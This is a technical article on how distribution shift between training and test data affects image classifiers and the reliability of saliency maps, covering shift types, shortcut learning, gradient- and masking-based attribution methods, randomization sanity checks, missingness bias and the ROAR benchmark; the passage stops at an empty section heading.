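# Distribution shift between training and test data and the reliability of saliency explanations

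## What saliency maps and distribution shift are

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a model's output. Developers use these maps, usually laid over the original picture as a coloured heatmap, to see which parts of the picture a prediction depended on. Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of its test or deployment data. It matters for saliency maps because people often take a sensible-looking map as a reason to trust a model on new pictures, although the model learned the dependence shown in the map from its training data, which may differ from those pictures.

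### Training, testing and the kinds of shift

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each possible label $y$. For a chest X-ray, $x$ is a grid of pixel brightnesses and $y$ might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training algorithm uses a large set of labeled images to adjust the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The scores then estimate $P(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image.

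To check the estimate, developers keep some labelled images out of training and test the classifier on them. They normally split the collection at random so that both parts come from the same distribution, an arrangement known as i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). Test images of this kind are called in-distribution, and images that differ systematically from the training set are called out-of-distribution. A good in-distribution score is evidence only about further images from the same source. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images in clinical use arrive without verified labels, so a hospital may have no direct way to see that accuracy has fallen.

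The joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)$, and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes between training and test.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y|x)$ stays the same. PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, contains images from two scanners, split about 60% to 40%. A pneumonia classifier trained mainly on images from one scanner and tested mainly on images from the other faces covariate shift if the same image implies the same chance of pneumonia on both. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) produced such shifts by varying the mix of scanners in their test sets, and found that they were often hard to detect from the classifier's outputs. On mammograms, with 250 examinations to test, a statistical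 comparison of outputs detected 25% of scanner shifts, while comparisons of image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

Label shift, also called prevalence shift, is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x|y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, that flags 5% of patients in January. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given a particular X-ray rise by the same factor as the overall odds. If the true rate in January is 5%, that factor is about 53, so the same X-ray that should get a 10% probability of pneumonia in August should get about 85% in January.

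Roschewitz and colleagues write label shift with $P(y|x)$ fixed, whereas the standard definition fixes $P(x|y)$, so by the same arithmetic $P(y|x)$ normally changes. Both can stay fixed when the image completely determines the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. In that case $P(y|x)$ is 0 or 1 and doesn't change however common the disease becomes.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y|x)$ that comes from a change in what the label means, so that the same X-ray would count as pneumonia in one dataset and not in another. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, collected evidence that this is common. When three readers relabelled part of a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health, they did not all agree on "airspace opacity" in 10% of images and on "nodule/mass" in 6%. The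 collection's original labels agreed much less with later relabellings, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) as low as 10% for pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues conclude that changed labels, more than changed images, explain why X-ray models do badly on other datasets. The relabelling figures are direct evidence that labels are inconsistent, but they don't show that this matters more than changes in the images, since the datasets also differ in machines and patients.

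The type of shift to expect depends partly on where the labels came from. If a laboratory test confirms the disease, the disease causes the appearance of the image, and a change in prevalence produces label shift. If a radiologist assigns the label by looking at the image, the image causes the label, and a new annotation policy produces concept shift. Castro and colleagues observe that labels taken from written radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood results.

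The remedies also differ. If developers know the new prevalence, they can correct for label shift by weighting each training example by its label's new frequency divided by its old one. No such correction exists for concept shift unless someone knows how the labelling changed, and the only sure repair may be to label images again. Real changes of setting often combine several shifts, and some shifts fall outside these three types. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026) lists a fourth, conditional shift, in which $P(x|y)$ changes because the disease itself looks different in another population or on another device.

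### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. For example, a metal token that one hospital places on its X-rays predicts pneumonia if that hospital treats unusually many pneumonia patients. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue, and defines it as a rule that works on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution data.

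In one demonstration, every training image showed a star or a moon. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left, moons were always in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. A simple three-layer network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved.

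Moving the objects is covariate shift, since a star is still a star in any position. Covariate shift would not harm a classifier that had the right $P(y|x)$ for every possible image, but training constrains a classifier only where there are training images, and there were no stars in the top left. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in the data, so no i.i.d. test could have revealed which one the network used.

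### Four saliency methods

A saliency method is a procedure that computes saliency maps. In what follows, $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ on image $x$.

The input gradient is the oldest of the four in spirit and the cheapest to compute. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $f_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

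$$M_{i} = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, which is not quite the same as the pixel having contributed to the score.

The difference shows up where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the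 actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, this gives $x$ a score of 1, as it should. In general the pixel scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline, but a different baseline can change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the function $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each input receives ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are correct relative to their baselines.

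Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the network's internal features instead of its pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which records how strongly one learned feature responds at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to obtain a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and discards negative values:

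$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image. The result is smooth and easy to read but blurry, because many standard networks reduce a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, where each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM is among the most common methods in radiology.

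Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a score for the region $r$ under the square, this amounts to

$$M_r = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus r})$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with $r$ covered. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". This is an intervention with a visible result, which makes it the easiest of the four to explain to a layperson, though some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar grey square and not from the loss of the face.

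### Measures of accuracy and similarity

Four measures recur in the research on maps and shift. The first concerns predictions and the others compare maps or regions.

- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pure label shift leaves it unchanged, because it compares one positive with one negative however many there are of each.
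- IoU, intersection over union, is the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. To apply it to a saliency map, a researcher must first choose a cut-off that turns the scores into a region.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch in mean brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ it equals $\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$, where the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.
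- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, sorts the pixels or features of each map by importance and correlates the two orderings. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse.

A prediction has no single saliency map, because different attribution methods can produce different maps for it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This gives some reason for caution, but the methods measure different things, so some disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is faulty.

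### Three questions that a map raises

People who look at a heatmap tend to conflate three questions: whether the map describes the model correctly, whether the model uses sensible evidence, and whether that evidence will still be predictive on new data.

Researchers call a map faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, which is agreement with what a clinician expects to see. A faithful map of a model that relies on a scanner artefact will look implausible. A plausible but unfaithful map is more troublesome, because it looks exactly like a good one. An odd map is also hard to interpret. If it marks the corner of an X-ray, the model may be bad or the map may be inaccurate. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed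 to distinguish the model's errors from the explanation method's, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

Even if a saliency map is faithful, someone who knows the subject must still judge whether the evidence the model used is sensible. The map helps that person less than it seems to, because it shows where the evidence is but not which property of that region the model used. For example, an occlusion map of the network that sorted stars from moons by position would highlight the star, because covering the star removes evidence of both its position and its shape. An observer might well conclude that the network recognised stars by their shape.

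A classifier that relies on sensible evidence can still fail at a new hospital. It may respond to a real opacity in the lung and still be wrong because a new scanner renders opacities with less contrast, because pneumonia has become fifty times as common, or because the new hospital's radiologists use the word "pneumonia" differently. A classifier that relies on a shortcut, meanwhile, can keep working for years in the hospital whose data contained the shortcut. Whether the evidence remains reliable depends on the new data distribution, which is not used to compute the saliency map. The direct way to find out is an external test, on data from an institution or source that contributed nothing to training.

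## Why a saliency map depends on the training data

A saliency method computes a map from an image $x$ and a model's weights $\theta$. The weights are the output of a training algorithm $T$, which starts from a training set $D$ and some random choices $r$, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The map is therefore

$$M(x,\theta)=M\big(x,\,T(D,r)\big)$$

Two small examples, with two features instead of thousands of pixels, show how $D$ and $r$ each affect the map.

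### A disease feature and a site marker

Suppose half of all patients have a disease (label $y=+1$) and half do not ($y=-1$). A classifier receives two numbers from each X-ray. The disease feature $x_1$, perhaps the density of an opacity, has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. The site marker $x_2$, perhaps the brightness of a metal token, has a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 0.25 in the training data. $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given the label.

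By Bayes' rule, the log odds of disease are

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1|x)}{P(y=-1|x)}=\frac{2x_1}{1}+\frac{2x_2}{0.25}=2x_1+8x_2$$

Halving this gives the score $f(x)=x_1+4x_2$, which has the same sign, so the best classifier predicts disease when $f(x)$ is positive. The marker gets four times the weight of the disease feature because it has a quarter of the variance. The gradient map is $(1,4)$ for every patient in every hospital.

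For a patient with the disease, the score has mean $1+4=5$ and variance $1+16\times0.25=5$, so the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(5/\sqrt5)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the marker has the same variance but mean 0 at another hospital, the mean score falls to 1. If the marker's mean there is $-y$, the mean score is $-3$ and most predictions are wrong.

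| Hospital | Gradient map of $x_1+4x_2$ | Accuracy of $x_1+4x_2$ | Accuracy of $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | (1, 4) | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Marker uninformative | (1, 4) | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Marker reversed | (1, 4) | 9.0% | 84.1% |

A developer who compared the two models on held-out patients from the training hospital would choose the one that uses the marker, because the other scores more than 14 percentage points lower on those patients.

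A reader who knows that $x_2$ is a site marker, and that other hospitals place their tokens differently, can take the map as a warning. Researchers plant shortcuts in training data to test how often people notice such warnings. But the map doesn't show how the marker relates to disease at other hospitals. Integrated gradients has the same limitation, even though its scores change with the patient. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, an X-ray with features $(1,-1)$ gets the scores $(1,-4)$, so the marker pushes the prediction strongly towards "no disease". That is correct at the training hospital, where such a patient has a 0.25% chance of having the disease. At the hospital with the reversed marker, a patient with the same X-ray and the same map has a chance above 99.99%.

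Changing the training hospital changes the map. If the marker has mean $my$ in the training data, the best score is $x_1+4m\,x_2$. The map is therefore $(1,0)$ for a model trained where the marker is uninformative ($m=0$), and $(1,-4)$ for one trained where the marker is reversed ($m=-1$). The usual gradient map shows absolute values, so it would look the same for the reversed model as for the original one, even though increasing the marker lowers the score in the reversed model and raises it in the original.

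### Features that always agree

In the site-marker example, the training data favour one set of weights. Now suppose instead that $x_1=x_2$ for every training patient. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, like any pair $(a,1-a)$, then produce the same score for each patient. In-distribution tests cannot distinguish between these weights, just as they cannot separate shape from position in the stars and moons example. On a test input of $(1,-1)$, however, the three listed pairs give outputs of 1, −1 and 0.

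A developer can tell from the gradient map, but not from in-distribution accuracy, which of the three models training has produced, because their maps are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. For a linear model, the developer can also use the map to work out what the model will do when the features disagree.

Which model the developer gets depends on $r$. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the training inputs, which all have the form $(t,t)$, so every step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount and the difference $w_1-w_2$ stays at its initial value. If training brings the sum of the weights to 1, weights that start at $(0.6,-0.4)$ end at $(1,0)$, and weights that start at $(-0.4,0.6)$ end at $(0,1)$. The contrast between the two features in the saliency map therefore comes from the random start, and more data of the same kind would not change it.

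*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from a structural failure, in which a model does better on the training data by relying on a bad cue. The site marker causes a structural failure, so two developers who trained on those data would get the same faulty model. When features always agree in the training data, two developers might get models that fail on different patients.

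Genetics provides a close real-world parallel. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants are almost interchangeable as predictors. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each using a different set of representatives from groups of highly correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on subjects the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British results were of little use for choosing a model that would transfer.

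The same thing happens in deep networks that differ only in their random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty networks to recognise everyday objects, and their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The classifiers' AUC varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. This difference is unlikely to be chance (one-sided p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. The evidence was weaker for ten skin-condition classifiers. Their accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one skin type (p = 0.03), but sampling noise could explain the variation for the others tested.

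These experiments measured predictions, not saliency maps. They make it plausible that models trained with the same procedure would also have different saliency maps, but they don't show that someone could tell from a map computed on a familiar image which model will fail on an unfamiliar one.

### Directions in which the data never vary

The trouble with $x_1=x_2$ is that the training inputs all lie on a line, and the labels constrain the model only along that line. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give a general version. Suppose that every training image satisfies $\hat w^\top x=b$, so that the images lie on a flat surface and $\hat w$ is perpendicular to it. For any number $\lambda$, the two scores

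$$w^\top x+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^\top x+\lambda(\hat w^\top x-b)+c$$

are equal for every image on the surface, because the added term is zero there. Their gradients, however, are $w$ and $w+\lambda\hat w$. The training loss depends only on scores at the training images, so the data cannot favour one value of $\lambda$ over another. In the two-feature case, $\hat w=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$. Starting from $w=(0.5,0.5)$, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives the map $(1,0)$ and a $\lambda$ of −0.5 gives $(0,1)$.

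Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that photographs lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Anders and colleagues prove that, as with a flat surface, the data determine the gradient along the manifold but not in the directions perpendicular to it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a collection of such images varied in 1,000 independent ways, the data would leave the gradient undetermined in more than 149,000 directions, and most of an input-gradient map could reflect those directions.

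"Open" means that the data do not determine the weights, which doesn't make them arbitrary. Real images contain a little noise in every direction, and the network's design and training algorithm also restrict the weights. A common penalty on large weights would always select $(0.5,0.5)$ in the two-feature example, but that choice would come from the penalty, not from evidence about the disease.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting a map onto the directions in which the data vary. This makes maps more stable, and in the two-feature example it turns all three into $(0.5,0.5)$. However, the projection also removes information that matters under distribution shift. The removed part is irrelevant for patients whose features agree, but it makes the three models give different answers on $(1,-1)$. A new scanner that changes images in a direction absent from the training set could expose such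 a difference.

### Randomization tests

The argument so far assumes that a saliency map reflects the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In their parameter randomization test, they computed a trained network's map for an image, replaced learned weights with random ones, and computed the map again. They randomized the layers either cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, or one at a time, leaving the rest intact. If a method's maps hardly change when the learned weights are gone, the maps cannot be a guide to what the network learned.

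In their data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that an image of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces similar maps for both networks, its maps reveal nothing about the relation between images and labels.

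Adebayo and colleagues judged that the input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods stayed almost unchanged however much of the network was randomized. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because its maps before and after randomization were also among the most similar as measured by SSIM, along with those of the two failing methods.

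In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between absolute scores also remained high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because of the formula, which for a linear model multiplies each weight by $x_i-x'_i$. With random weights and a black baseline, the map is therefore a noisy copy of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that can outline the right object without using a trained model.

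Passing these tests shows little about a saliency method. The input gradient passes easily in the site-marker example, because random weights would change its map and shuffled labels would leave both weights near zero. But its map is $(1,4)$ whether the accuracy is 98.7% or 9.0%.

### Later criticism and revised tests

Critics have mostly accepted that a map should depend on the weights, but dispute whether the tests measure this properly. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the findings. Both had helped invent integrated gradients, which had done poorly in the tests. They objected that the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels whose scores had to be zero because of the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero from every model, trained or random. The objection about signs is sound, as the marker weights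 of 4 and −4 illustrate, but the original warning still applies to the many people who look at heatmaps without signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task had confounded the results. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may have similar maps even if the saliency method is sensitive to the weights. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer differed from the most visible object. In one, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both maps looked different from a random network's.

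This is also direct evidence that training labels shape a map, since the two networks were tested on the same images but trained on labels that made different features useful. The result weakens the case against Guided Backprop in particular. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failure on one task doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both the input gradient and Guided Backprop pass a carefully designed test, the test is too weak to help choose between them.

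Another problem is that noisy maps score well on the tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the covariance term $\sigma_{ab}$ in the formula for SSIM. Two maps of random noise have an expected covariance of zero, which makes SSIM very small, so a method that ignored the model and produced noise would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their high scores.

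Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the randomized upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it for any $g$, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, they found that the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after they randomized a layer. They also ranked methods by how well the maps predicted the effect of covering regions with a blurred copy of the image. Guided Backprop did substantially better than the input gradient in this test, the reverse of their ranking under randomization. A weakness of this test is that partly blurred images are unlike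 the training data.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other, instead of comparing pairs of maps, measures how much a map's entropy (the disorder in its scores) rises when the whole network is randomized. The entropy version moved Guided Backprop above the input gradient. The maps from every method tested changed to some degree under randomization, so every method passed on a yes-or-no basis, but none did well in absolute terms, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below maps made of random numbers. The revised tests were usually more consistent than the original when the researchers repeated them under small disturbances, though often by a small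 margin.

Researchers still use the tests in 2026, but they choose the similarity measure more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a medical image classifier with a built-in map, the result depends heavily on the measure. After full randomization, the old and new maps had a negative rank correlation across image patches, and their top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which would look like a clear failure on its own, but cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

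*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, one of the saliency methods it proposes, by randomizing the last three layers of a network. Its maps before and after the randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00. The intact lower layers would account for some of that similarity, but a correlation so close to 1 suggests that the weights in those three layers had almost no effect on how the map ranked the pixels.

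## How masking parts of an image takes it outside the training data

Like occlusion, several popular saliency methods hide part of an image and score that part by the resulting change in the model's output. The altered images can lie far from the training data, where the data constrain the model least.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the picture into regions and hides many random combinations of them, whereas occlusion hides one region at a time. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which regions are visible, and each region's coefficient is its score. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also hides combinations of regions but scores them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is revealed,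 taken over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

All three methods have to fill the gap with something, because a convolutional network requires a number at every pixel. Suppose a classifier gives a brain scan a tumour score of 0.90. Greying out one patch lowers the score to 0.30, so occlusion gives the patch an importance score of 0.60. Filling the same patch with realistic tissue lowers the tumour score only to 0.85, so the patch's importance score is 0.05. The scan and the model are the same in both cases, so the twelvefold difference comes entirely from the fill.

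This may mean that the patch held little evidence and that the other 0.55 was a reaction to a grey square unlike anything in the training scans. But a realistic fill can also mislead. If the software that generated the tissue was guided by the rest of the tumour and filled the gap with more tumour, the score would hardly change even if the model relied heavily on the patch.

Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because the path from the baseline to the image can pass through pictures unlike any in the training set. Sarpong and Commey describe problems with the common baselines. Black pixels are themselves features of an image. The mean of a large photograph collection is a uniform grey, which no single photograph resembles. An "expected" baseline averages the scores over many training images, so each path starts from a real image but still passes through unrealistic blends of that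 image and the one being explained. Another variant runs from a heavily blurred copy to the sharp image, which avoids the problem with black, but its scores no longer add up pixel by pixel.

### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic change in a model's predictions caused by masking itself rather than by the loss of the hidden content. Jain, Salman and colleagues coined the term in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), after testing ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the network's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were black. With half of every photograph blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.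 A grid of black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the mask.

The bias also affected the maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random ones. The researchers then hid the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the predictions changed, a common test of whether a map is faithful. Hiding regions from the network's own map changed its predictions about as fast as hiding regions from another network's map or random regions, so the test could not have identified a good map in this setting.

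Results were much better for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the hidden patches, so they needed no fill. The transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image removed, and its own LIME map did better than the alternatives in the same test. This method doesn't work for convolutional networks.

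Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing class frequencies. If a model assigns a share $p_c$ of clean images and a share $q_c$ of masked images to class $c$, then

$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when a model predicts each class for the same share of masked images as clean ones. If a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of clean scans and 10% of masked ones, the divergence is about 0.37.

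The formula doesn't fully separate a reaction to the mask from a loss of evidence. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and a mask hides every scan completely. The best guess is then "healthy" for everyone, which gives a score of 0.51 even though the model has handled the masks perfectly. Errors can also cancel out. If masking changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the score would be zero.

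### A correction for medical models

Sridhar and colleagues found that masking non-critical regions of brain scans skewed a vision transformer's predictions towards "healthy". In one case, the model correctly predicted a tumour from the whole scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. The skew appeared across the dataset, even when they left the central patches, where tumours were most likely, unmasked. An occlusion map of such a model would mark irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour, because hiding them lowers the tumour score.

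Their correction, called MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. If $z$ is the list of scores for $m$ classes, the corrected scores are

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

where $W$ is an $m$-by-$m$ matrix and $b$ a list of $m$ numbers. The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on pairs of clean and masked inputs, so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class that the model gave to the clean version. For the four classes of brain scan this takes only 20 numbers. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no inferior local solutions in which an algorithm could get stuck. Because the bias grows with the size of the mask, they recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction, and for images they used sixteenths.

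They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: brain scans, chest X-rays, microscope images of breast tissue, two sets of medical exam questions and three tables of clinical measurements. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs or changing its architecture, but retraining did better on the brain scans, where it reduced the bias measure to 0.00067. A single correction for all mask sizes usually did worse than retraining, so MCal's advantage probably comes largely from fitting a separate correction for each size.

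Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of a model's outputs. The stronger evidence for this is that MCal made predictions on masked inputs more accurate. Matching class frequencies would be weak evidence, since adjusting $b$ alone could restore them without improving individual predictions.

The evidence for better saliency maps is less convincing. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP patch rankings for the corrected model scored better on sufficiency, a measure of how much confidence a model loses when only the top-ranked patches remain visible. Calculating sufficiency requires masking, so a model corrected for masking might score better even with a poor ranking. In selected examples, LIME also gave less importance to patches at the border of the scan, which makes the maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

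### Retraining after removal

Researchers also use masking to grade saliency methods, by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this test can mislead. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original fall occurred because they were unfamiliar to the network.

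Hooker and colleagues proposed an alternative called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each with the mean colour, and trains new networks on the modified images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better saliency method. To check this approach, they used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and ranked all 16 in exactly the reverse order of importance. Without retraining, removing the "top" features soon reduced accuracy, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

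On photographs, the input gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse under ROAR than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. In the earlier example of two features that always agree, the map $(1,0)$ is exactly right for a model that uses only $x_1$. But after removing $x_1$, a retrained model can use $x_2$ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give the correct map the lowest possible score. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone, so they test several removal levels. Testing several levels helps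 measure how much information the data contain, but it doesn't show which of two redundant features the original model used.

ROAR also gives better scores to maps whose highlighted pixels clump together. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds without using any saliency method. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the pixels were chosen at random, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Blurring a map makes the removed pixels clump together, so it should improve the map's score even though it can't add any information about the model. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. This makes either benchmark's rankings of sharp and blurry methods hard to trust.

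### Explanations that depend on the random seed

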